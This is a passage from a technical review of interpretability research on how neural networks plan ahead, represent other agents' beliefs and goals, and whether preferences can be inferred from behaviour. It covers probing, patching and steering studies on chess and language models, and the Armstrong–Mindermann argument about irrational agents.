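| Leela's third move, solved puzzles | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Leela's third move, forgotten puzzles | Yes | Yes | No, Leela plays a different first move |
| Opponent's reply on a separate square | Yes | No significant direct effect found | No evidence that it does |
| Rhyme at the line break, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none | No, the first line's last word does |
| Rhyme at the line break, Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes | Often after patching, but the model can manage without it |

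Both kinds of Leela puzzle involve the same look-ahead and the same attention head. Whether look-ahead determines the move depends on the other influences on the move in that position, so a mechanism confirmed on one set of inputs may not determine the output on another. In Qwen and Llama, the word decoded at the line break usually matches what the model goes on to write, but only because both depend on the end of the first line.

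### Whose plan is it?

Leela's look-ahead belongs to the host network, because that network learned from its own games and had no other player to imitate. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so the rhyme it encodes at the line break could be a plan for its own output or a representation of what the writer intends.

Learning to predict other people's writing is enough to produce such a plan. Maar and colleagues found that line-break steering also works in the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In a discussion of the Haiku study, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of its researchers explains the incentive to plan using the answer "An astronomer". A network can't reliably predict "An" unless it has already worked out the noun. The person who wrote the answer also had to choose the noun before writing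 "An", so the network's plan will normally contain the same word as the writer's.

Training can change how much a network has to plan for itself. Hanna and Ameisen note that during ordinary pretraining, the network always continues from the real text, so it never has to continue from a badly prepared line of its own. A network that learns from its own outputs does, which gives it more reason to plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models with assistant training, as expected if this argument is right, but those models were also better at rhyming in general. Planning that appeared only after a network learned from its own outputs would be more likely to belong to the host network.

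A writer's mistakes could help to distinguish a representation of the writer's plan from a plan based only on the network's own knowledge of English. Suppose a text alternates between couplets by two poets, Kim and Lee, and Kim wrongly believes that "bear" rhymes with "fear". Each then begins a new couplet with a line ending in "bear". If the network represents the writer's plan, words like "near" should be decodable at the line break for Kim, and words like "care" for Lee. If it uses only its own knowledge, words like "care" should be decodable for both. If "care" and "near" were both decodable after Kim's line but patching showed that only "near" affected the next line, the network would be representing Kim's mistaken plan separately from the correct rhyme.

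That result would still not show that the network stores the plan as Kim's, since it might work out a suitable rhyme only when one is due. To test this, a researcher could have Lee interrupt with a complete couplet after Kim's first line, and patch Kim's planned rhyme before the interruption. If the network has attached the plan to Kim, her second line should take the new rhyme and Lee's couplet should be unaffected. If the plan is only for whatever the network writes next, the new rhyme should appear in Lee's lines instead. If neither poet's lines changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network could have worked out the original rhyme again from Kim's first line.

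## How language models represent what others believe

Kim wrongly believes that "bear" rhymes with "fear", so predicting her next line requires keeping her belief separate from the facts. Since 1983, psychologists have studied when children learn to do this by using the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something untrue. Children learn to track other people's mental states between the ages of about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In one false-belief story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. David comes home, and the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", which should be completed with "garage".

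A value learner needs the same ability. Without it, the learner might infer from David's walk to the garage that he doesn't want the wine.

### Why right answers are not enough

Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. A research assistant had written 40 new stories for the test, so the model could not have memorised them. But a model can get the right answer by recognising the type of story. Tomer Ullman tested this in 2023 by changing details that affect what a character knows. In a well-known story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and assumes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. Models that had passed the standard task did badly on stories altered like this.

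Wrong answers are ambiguous too. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a reply to Ullman that attributes many of the errors to weak world models. A model that hasn't learned that people can see through transparent plastic will fail the popcorn story even if it perfectly tracks what each character has seen.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on 192 passages like the one about David. In half of the passages, the character is present when the object moves, so the character's belief about its location is true. Every passage mentions both locations twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last location mentioned. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations.

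Fourteen of the models, or 34 percent, reliably assigned more probability to the original location when the character was absent. The best models favoured the right location 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent for the average model and 82.7 percent for the 613 people who took the same test. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The sample did not include the strongest commercial models, which may well do better.

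Wording alone can affect the score. In one experiment, some passages ended with "John thinks the book is in the" and others with "John looks for the book in the". Both models and people were more likely to choose the original location after "thinks", whether or not John had seen the book move. People often write "he thinks" when they consider someone mistaken, so a model could learn the association without tracking what John saw. If it always chose the original location after "thinks", it would get every false-belief passage with that wording right and every true-belief one wrong. Testing both kinds of passage exposes this shortcut, but there may be others that nobody has thought to control for. Researchers have therefore looked inside the network for representations of beliefs.

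### Probes for two points of view

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) paired stories with statements that could be true or false. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. One statement paired with this story was "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". For every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, they trained one linear probe to classify the statement as true or false from the reader's point of view and another to classify it from Noor's.

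Probes on many heads decoded the reader's view. Noor's view was much harder to decode. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

The reader only needs to know whether the statement matches the pitcher, but whether Noor would agree also depends on whether she saw the swap. Her view matches the reader's if she saw it and is the opposite if she didn't. A linear probe can't combine these two facts by itself, which is also why linear probes for "black" failed in Othello. The result for Noor therefore means that the network must have done at least some of the combining. Still, it might reverse the statement's truth value when it encounters "does not see", without representing what Noor thinks is in the pitcher.

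Zhu and colleagues also steered the model towards treating the statement as true for Noor and false for the reader. This raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 percent but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95 to 85 percent. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another. False-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 37 to 38 percent.

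Later work made the probes look less dependable. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found in 2024 that belief representations are sensitive to changes in the prompt, although editing the activations can correct the resulting errors (recounted in Steele, Wen and Han, 2026, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*). A probe trained on one version of Noor's story could therefore give a wrong reading of her beliefs when the story is told differently. Probes also don't show how the network computes what Noor believes.

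### Looking back through the story

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) traces how models answer questions about a character's beliefs. The paper studies Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most detail and also examines Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

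The network keeps one copy of a label with a piece of information in the story and puts another copy where it will use that information. An attention head then matches the two copies and retrieves the information, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the two halves of a ticket. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. In Llama-3-70B, the process has four steps.

1. The network labels people, objects and drinks by their order in the story. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the jar is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. In layers 20 to 34, the words for the characters and objects carry their labels.
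2. The network copies the character and object labels to the word for the drink. "Coffee" now carries the labels for Carla and the cup along with its own label, "second drink". Patching locates this information in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question arrives, the network copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt, by layer 34. They match the labels at "coffee", and the first lookback retrieves "second drink". The last token holds this label in layers 34 to 52.
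4. Between layers 52 and 56, the second lookback uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee", which becomes the answer.

The network has to process the story before it reaches the question. Labelling each drink lets it answer many possible questions later without working out every answer in advance.

The best evidence for the third step comes from a patching experiment. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the jar with water. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. The researchers patched the last token of the original prompt with activations from this story. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test items, because the patch carried the word itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Here the patch carried the label "first drink",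 and the first drink in the original story is beer. This result is hard to explain without something like the proposed label.

Each of the other experiments also used 80 items, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention. In one example, exchanging the labels at the two drinks made the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee".

A third lookback handles who can see whom. If nobody can see anyone else and the model is asked what Carla believes the jar contains, it should answer "unknown". Adding the sentence "Carla can observe Bob's actions" changes the right answer to "beer". Prakash and colleagues propose that the network gives this sentence a visibility label and later uses the label to retrieve information about Bob.

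The researchers tested this by patching activations from a story in which Carla could see Bob into one in which she couldn't. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they patched both places together. The ticket explanation predicts this, because patching one place updates only one part of the ticket, which then no longer matches the other. Because the story had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what the lookback retrieves, although it may be Bob's order label.

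No character in these basic stories believes anything false. Carla either knows what is in a container or doesn't. A network can therefore answer the first question by recalling who put what where, almost without considering what anyone believes. Prakash and colleagues report finding the same mechanism with stories from the collection that includes Noor's, where characters do have false beliefs.

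The network attaches information about Carla to the words for things she has handled, under the label "second character", and assembles her belief when a question requires it. An investigator looking for agents would therefore find no component in the network that contains her beliefs.

### One slot and two routers

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses stories in which a character's belief contradicts the truth. In one story, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is, and "red" when asked what color it is.

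Steele and colleagues looked for the activations that distinguish these answers in several open models, mostly with 7 or 14 billion weights. They used a targeted form of patching, in which a training procedure searches for a small group of directions in the activations, called a subspace. Copying only this subspace from another input is meant to change the answer to the one that fits that input. They then tested each subspace on new items and compared it with random subspaces of the same size.

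Steele and colleagues found a subspace, at the colour words, that controls the model's answers about what Anna, a character in the stories, believes. When they copied its contents from a story about a red cup into one about a blue cup, the model answered that Anna thought the cup was red. But the subspace also affected answers about the cup's real colour, 87 to 95 percent as strongly as it affected answers about her belief. They call it a value slot because it stores a colour without specifying whether that colour is Anna's belief or a fact.

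In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the same words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna or the sentence about reality. The source is therefore decodable at the colour word, even though the slot that controls the answer does not distinguish between the two sentences.

The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the question, using a second kind of subspace that the researchers call a router. To test it, they copied the router's contents from a separate text, in which someone believes a different object is green, into a neutral question about the cup. The model would normally answer this question with the real colour, red, but the copied contents made it use Anna's belief and answer "blue". If the router had carried a colour, the answer would have been "green". The test succeeded in every case across the models studied.

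Belief and reality have separate routers, and using the wrong one never recovered more than 28 percent of the effect. Steele and colleagues also removed each router from otherwise normal runs of OLMo-2-7B. Removing the belief router cut correct answers about belief from 95.6 percent to zero, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100 to 2.2 percent. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect. The ablation tests whether the network normally uses these routers, since a trained subspace might be an effective way to manipulate the network even if the network doesn't normally use it.

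In other stories, the model had to infer the belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting. Changing which painter Carol sees changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 percent of cases. A subspace trained on stated beliefs also had most of its usual effect on these inferred beliefs, and vice versa. In the versions of the models without assistant training, the figures ranged from 74 to 97 percent. Steele and colleagues conclude that a stated belief enters the slot directly, while a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues described computes an inferred belief and writes it to the same slot. They have not traced the circuit that performs this inference.

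### Why a painting can look like a believer

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* extends the analysis to other contexts where something differs from present reality. For example, a flower that is red now may be purple in a painting, may have been white yesterday, or might be blue if things were different. Philosophers and linguists usually give belief, fiction, time and possibility separate logical treatments. Steele and colleagues tested whether language models also handle them separately.

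They trained a router subspace to control the answer in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to the others. They then calculated

transfer index = (c − r) / (w − r)

Here c is how often the trained subspace changes the answer as intended in another kind of context, w is how often it does so in the kind it was trained on, and r is how often a random subspace does so. If c is 0.83, w is 1 and r is 0.35, for example, the index is 0.48 / 0.65, or about 0.74. An index of 0 means the trained subspace transfers no better than a random one, and an index of 1 means it works as well in other contexts as in the kind it was trained on.

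The average index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance to count an index of 0.7 or higher as a shared mechanism, so Falcon3 only just qualified. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. Subspaces trained on the past also worked for the future, which had not been part of the training.

All three models have about 3 billion weights or fewer. In the paper on belief, they did not reliably track who saw which painter, at least without worked examples in the prompt. The transfer result for belief therefore applies to stated beliefs, such as "Alice believes the flower is green", and not to beliefs the model must infer from what Alice saw.

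The result makes it harder to find agents in a world model. A search for places where the model keeps a version of events separate from reality would find Anna, but also paintings, past times and hypotheticals, because the machinery marks contexts, only some of which belong to agents. A painting canv give its own version of the flower's colour, and the network can handle that version much as it handles Anna's, although a painting has no beliefs to act on.

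The network does not represent these contexts entirely alike. In probing experiments, its representation of belief was more similar to that of reported speech than to those of paintings, films or the past. A detector might use this difference to pick out contexts that involve a person's attitude. But dreams were grouped with paintings and films, even though they also involve a person's mind. Each group also contained only two or three kinds of context.

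A defender of agent-finding can reply that a shared format may still carry information about a particular person. The lookback mechanism uses the same kind of label for every character, but a character's label is part of the address that the network uses to retrieve a drink. The label therefore helps determine whose belief the model reports.

There is also some evidence that networks create separate routers for closely related contexts. "Alice believes the cup is red" and "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" share a value slot but use different routers, and neither router works for the other sentence. Steele and colleagues found a similar separation in one 14-billion-parameter model between a character's belief and what a second character thinks that belief is.

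None of this shows that the network has a separate router for each person. The stories that set belief against reality contain only one believer, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a router for Anna's beliefs from a router for beliefs in general. They could test this with a story in which Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green, and it is really red. Suppose they copy the router from a question about Anna in another story into a question about what Ben thinks. The answer will still be "green" if the router only selects belief over reality, but will change to "blue" if it also selects the person.

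### Belief heads

Some researchers have looked for individual attention heads that handle beliefs. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes and runs interpretability experiments. In one project, the system studied beliefs that conflict with facts a model learned in training. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, while the model has learned that it is in New Jersey. The system asked each model where James thinks the final is and where it really is.

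In Pythia-1B, a small open model, removing one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on the questions about belief from 86 to 34 percent. It had little effect on the questions about facts or on the model's general ability to predict text. Removing three heads in later layers cut accuracy on the questions about facts from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on the questions about belief to 100 percent. Removing random heads made little difference. The system found similar belief heads in other small models from the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen families, but in the larger ones, recovering the fact depended on more heads.

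These ablations are good evidence that the heads affect the answers, but the heads may not represent beliefs. The prompt about James mentions Los Angeles but not New Jersey, so a model can answer the question about belief by copying the only location given. A head that copies recently stated answers would look like a belief head. The later heads might then suppress the copied answer in favour of the remembered one, which would explain why removing them improved the answers about belief.

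Steele and colleagues found that copying can greatly inflate a score. They tested a model with 3 billion weights on stories about one character's view of another's belief. When the story mentioned only one colour, the model scored 94 percent. When it also mentioned the real colour, the score fell to 28 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two. A version of the James prompt that also mentioned New Jersey would therefore be a better test of the belief head.

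*Mechanist* also reports that much larger models have trouble with conflicting beliefs. In multiple-choice tests, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 49.3 percent of questions about a character's belief, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 54.9 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69.3 percent. All three answered almost every question about the facts correctly. Newer models may do better. In the tests by Steele and colleagues, even the older GPT-4o made no mistakes about what colour each character believed a cup was. One likely reason is that the colour of an imaginary cup doesn't conflict with anything a model has learned.

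A value learner would often face the harder case, because it would have accurate information about many things that the people it models get wrong. If it attributed that information to them, it would infer the wrong reasons for their actions. For example, it might conclude that someone who takes a useless medicine doesn't want to recover.

### Do these states count as beliefs?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for deciding whether an internal state is belief-like. The criteria are for a language model's own beliefs about the world, so they need some adapting to apply to the beliefs of an agent it models.

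A state that represents a character's beliefs is accurate if it tends to match those beliefs, including the mistaken ones, whereas accuracy normally means matching the truth. The probes for Noor's view partly meet this standard, with over 80 percent accuracy in the best heads. The lookback and router experiments used stories about which the models usually answered questions correctly, so they explain how the models reach correct answers but not how often the models get a belief wrong.

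Coherence requires a person's represented beliefs to be consistent with each other. If the network represents Noor as 90 percent sure that the pitcher contains oat milk, it should represent her as at most 10 percent sure that it contains almond milk. Her belief about the pitcher should also be consistent with what she thinks is in the cappuccino she pours from it. Accuracy on separate questions doesn't establish coherence, and most of the experiments test beliefs about a single object at a time.

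Uniformity means that the network represents beliefs in the same way across subjects and situations. The value slot does well on this criterion, since it is used for both stated and inferred beliefs and worked about as well when Steele and colleagues replaced the colours with materials. A router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Bortoletto and colleagues' results with different prompts count against uniformity, although that evidence comes from probes.

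The strongest evidence comes from tests of whether the model uses its representations of beliefs. Patching the lookback labels changes the model's answers as the researchers predicted, and removing a router prevents the model from answering one kind of question but not the other. However, most of these tests measure only how the model answers questions about beliefs. A value learner also needs the represented belief to affect what the network predicts the person will do.

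The information a model uses to report a person's belief may differ from the information it uses to predict that person's actions. In an experiment that did not involve beliefs, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule for sorting objects: blue and green ones go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. Intervening on one subspace changed the colour that the model reported every time, but never changed who received the object. Intervening on another changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32 percent of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for reporting the colour also changed the recipient about half the time. If beliefs work in the same way, an investigator could correctly identify the belief that the model would report for Anna and still miss the information it uses to predict her actions.

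Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that beliefs and predicted actions are connected. They applied the steering direction found with questions about what a character believes to questions about what the character will do next. In false-belief stories, Mistral's accuracy rose modestly, from 30 to 40 percent, compared with 31 percent for a random direction.

### Beliefs that nobody states

Almost all of these stories are a few sentences long, and a narrator either states the belief or specifies what the character saw. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used simple videos instead, in which two characters move between three rooms and closing a door blocks their view. Probes on models that process both video and text could decode whether a statement matched a character's point of view. However, the character's knowledge still follows from a single rule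 about doors, and the models received a written description along with the video.

Observers of real people often have to infer a belief from an action. The models that Zhu and colleagues compared in 2024 were much worse at this than at inferring a belief from what a character had seen. In false-belief stories, GPT-4 identified the character's belief 98 percent of the time when told what the character had seen, but only 53 percent of the time when it had to infer the belief from what the character did. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the latter task was 22 percent, which steering raised to 44 percent. Current models may be much better at this, but the studies of lookbacks and routers do not explain how a network would do it.

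People are also uncertain about many things that matter to them. Someone who buys fire insurance, for example, need not believe that their house will burn down. Experiments rarely test whether models represent this kind of uncertainty. Steele and colleagues found that a capable model had no trouble with "used to believe" or "no longer believes", but often confused what a character might believe with what that character does believe. If Anna believed the cup was red but might believe it was blue, the model tended to answer "red" for both.

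The narrator in these stories is always reliable, so if the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, she does. In ordinary text, people describe their own beliefs, and they may be joking, being polite or lying. Someone who turns down an invitation by saying "the restaurant is probably full" may believe it, or may prefer to stay at home. To tell which, a network has to model what the person wants as well as what they believe.

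## How goals are represented, and whether they can be told apart from beliefs and habits

A search for goals inside a network can find a goal that the network itself pursues, a goal that it attributes to an agent it models, or a regularity that can be explained without a goal, such as a person's habit of turning left. A system designed to learn human values can use only the goals that the network attributes to people.

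### Goals of the host network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) is an early study of a host's goal. It examines a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in a small area in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Training had not favored one destination over the other, because the two had always coincided. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the network's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese.

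About halfway through a maze-solving network, 11 of 128 channels marked the position of the cheese on a small map of the maze. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation in one channel often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the network better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

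Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but "beliefs about where the cheese is" would fit the results equally well. After each edit, the network behaved as if the cheese had moved. An edit that changed the network's goal would make it ignore the cheese and pursue something else.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a language model's goal from its representation of a maze. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mazes written as text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Probes recovered a rough map that placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal using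 an inaccurate map. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes read the map also had no effect, so the model may not use the information there.

The same study describes a habit that an observer who didn't know the task might mistake for a goal. In some mazes, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model collected the key every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

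In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They count an internal state as a goal if it forms before the action, can lead to different actions in different settings, and lasts until the action is complete. They asked the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write programs that carried out two to four listed subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and identified 122 attention heads that encode the next subtask.

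When the researchers injected the output of these heads into a separate run of the model, which had no other information about the program, the model could describe the coming subtask. Three tokens before the subtask's code began, the description was right more than 90 percent of the time. Injecting the same output into a C++ program made the model begin the subtask there in 96 percent of cases. A habit of writing particular words after other words can't explain this, because the code differs between languages.

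The model seems to reread the goal in the prompt repeatedly and check it against the code written so far, rather than carry it forward from token to token. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to a subtask from the other description about 94 percent of the time. The goal is therefore visible in the input, as the targets are in Sokoban. When a prompt only illustrated a rule, for example with pairs of opposites, the readout named the rule only 36.2 percent of the time on average. People seldom state their goals, so the lower figure is more relevant to value learning.

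These experiments also can't separate the host's goal from the user's, because each subtask is both what the user asked for and what the model does next.

### Goals of modelled agents

There is less evidence on how models represent other agents' goals than on how they represent other agents' beliefs. Researchers have traced how a language model retrieves what a character believes, but apparently nobody has traced in similar detail how a model infers what a character wants.

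The classic study, *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), introduced ToMnet, a network built to predict the behaviour of simulated agents. One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Another part uses the embedding to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. The design determines where the network represents each agent, so the researchers didn't have to search for the representation.

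In one experiment, each agent strongly preferred one of four objects on a grid and planned the best route to it. ToMnet's embeddings grouped the agents by favourite object, even when its only training task was to predict their next move. In another experiment, the agents had no preferences, only fixed probabilities of moving in each direction, and the embeddings grouped them by their most frequent move. ToMnet's embeddings therefore represented preferences in one population and habits in the other, depending on which predicted the agents' behaviour.

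A third population mixed blind agents, agents with sight but no memory, and agents with both. Rabinowitz and colleagues could see no structure in the embeddings until they limited how much information each one could carry. Two of an embedding's eight numbers then encoded the agent's type, and two others encoded its favourite object. For blind agents, the embedding encoded no favourite. Training had rewarded these agents too for reaching a particular object, but they couldn't see it, so their behaviour never revealed which one it was. A network trained on behaviour might encode just as little about what a person wants if that person has no means of pursuing it.

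*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, because the network it studies had no part reserved for describing agents. The network was an ordinary transformer, the type behind most language models, trained on records of agents visiting coloured squares in a set order. The records did not label the agents' goals, and the squares moved from one episode to the next, so no fixed series of moves would always reach the right colour. A linear probe could still identify which subgoal an agent was heading for, with increasing certainty as the agent made more moves.

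For each subgoal, the researchers then trained a small adjustment to the network's activations, leaving its weights unchanged. When they applied the adjustments one after another, the network itself pursued the subgoals with a high success rate, in new orders and in longer sequences than it had seen in training. This suggests the network had learned a reusable mechanism for reaching whichever subgoal the activations specified. The adjustments may have added some skill of their own, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples from better agents. The agents could see the whole grid, so the experiment can't show whether the network separates what an agent wants from what it mistakenly believes.

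Networks that play with others might learn about their partners' goals because doing so helps them play. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together and the best strategy depends on the partner's hidden characteristics. But both cooks want to make soup, so the characteristic worth learning could be the partner's ability or style rather than a goal. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to predict a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion. The designers chose the list of intentions and supplied the correct labels, so the result is evidence that a network can learn intentions with supervision, but doesn't show that it would learn them without it.

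### What users and negotiators want

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found that language models represent what their users want even when they fail to act on it. In each message, the user announced something they had made, such as a birdhouse. An earlier sentence showed whether the user wanted recognition or criticism, but the final sentences were identical in both cases. Just before the reply, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct identified perfectly which one the user wanted, even for phrasings it had not been trained on. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Five other models gave the same result.

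Probes also worked when the user never stated the wish. For example, someone who says the birdhouse is a present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while someone who plans to put it in a portfolio probably wants criticism. The probes were 87 to 95 percent accurate across the six models, compared with 65 percent for word counts.

When users wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B represented that wish but followed it only 65 percent of the time, and otherwise gave feedback they hadn't requested. Three of the six models had this problem by default. Steering raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate to 98 percent, but Kwon had to search for a layer where steering worked, and steering at full strength could override an explicit request for feedback. An investigator who judged the models by their replies would have underestimated what they represented about the user. However, the main test distinguishes only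 two wishes, both about what the assistant should say next.

Attempts to decode desires from longer conversations have produced weaker evidence. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, used dialogues in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. They injected activations from a model that had read a dialogue into a second copy of the model, then asked the copy how much each person wanted each item. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best accuracy was about 41 percent for one negotiator and 37 percent for the other. The earliest layers gave the best results, and the researchers conclude that these layers encode mental states. A simpler explanation is that early activations still contain most of the dialogue's wording, so the second copy can infer the desires from that.

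### One choice, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a perfect record of someone's behaviour does not determine their goals. The paper describes an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent values it. The planner is the rule that turns those numbers into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases.

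Suppose Ann always chooses the red door over the blue one, wherever the doors are. At least three combinations predict this.

| Reward for red | Reward for blue | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest reward | Red |
| −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest reward | Red |
| 0 | 0 | Choose red, whatever the rewards are | Red |

In the first row, Ann wants the red door and is rational. In the second, she wants to avoid it but is anti-rational, so she does what she least wants. In the third, she wants nothing and has a fixed habit of choosing the red door. A value learner would open the red door in the first case, lock it in the second and leave it alone in the third. Swapping the doors can rule out a habit of turning left, but it can't distinguish these three cases, because Ann would choose the red door in its new position in all of them.

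More observation doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what Ann would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Whatever the value learner does for Ann, under some reward function compatible with her behaviour, it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have.

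Choosing the simplest explanation may not pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given planner and reward function. Suppose that for Ann's true planner and reward this program is 1,000 bits long. Running the planner on the reward gives her behaviour, so perhaps 20 extra bits turn the program into a description of what she does. Another 20 could turn that description into the third explanation, in which the planner always produces this behaviour and the reward is zero. The third explanation is then at most 40 bits longer than the true one, and it may be much shorter if her behaviour has a simpler description. The second explanation also adds very few bits, because it only needs a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner.

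Simplicity therefore can't rule out either false explanation, and it may favour the habit explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify exactly how each bias affects each choice. In one experiment they cite, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove that the true explanation is longer, and the result they do prove depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long.

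They conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. Kosoy's g relies on one such assumption, that people achieve their goals better than chance.

### Models that assume the split

Bayesian theory-of-mind models, which psychologists use to explain how people interpret each other, build in an assumption of this kind. They start with prior probabilities for an agent's possible goals and beliefs, predict how an approximately rational agent would act in each case, and use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the observed actions. LIRAS, a recent model by Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models...*, uses the rule

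P(action) ∝ exp(Q)

Here Q is the action's estimated value to the agent, given its goals and beliefs. If Q is 1 for the door Ann wants and 0 for the other, she chooses the door she wants with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent, and the other door 27 percent of the time. If she is equally likely at first to want the red door or the blue one, one choice of red makes it 73 percent likely that she wants the red door, and three in a row make it 95 percent likely.

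This confidence depends on leaving out anti-rational planners, who choose in proportion to exp(−Q). Suppose we include them in the model and assume they are as common as rational ones. An anti-rational Ann who wants the blue door also chooses red 73 percent of the time, so the probability that Ann wants the red door stays at 50 percent, however often she chooses it.

LIRAS can infer beliefs along with goals. In one test, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and LIRAS infers from the route which food the student likes and where the student thought each truck was. Ying and colleagues scored these inferences by how closely they matched people's judgements, because the task has no independent correct answer. LIRAS matched those judgements much more closely than several large language models did. This is evidence that it captures how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't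 show that those interpretations are right.

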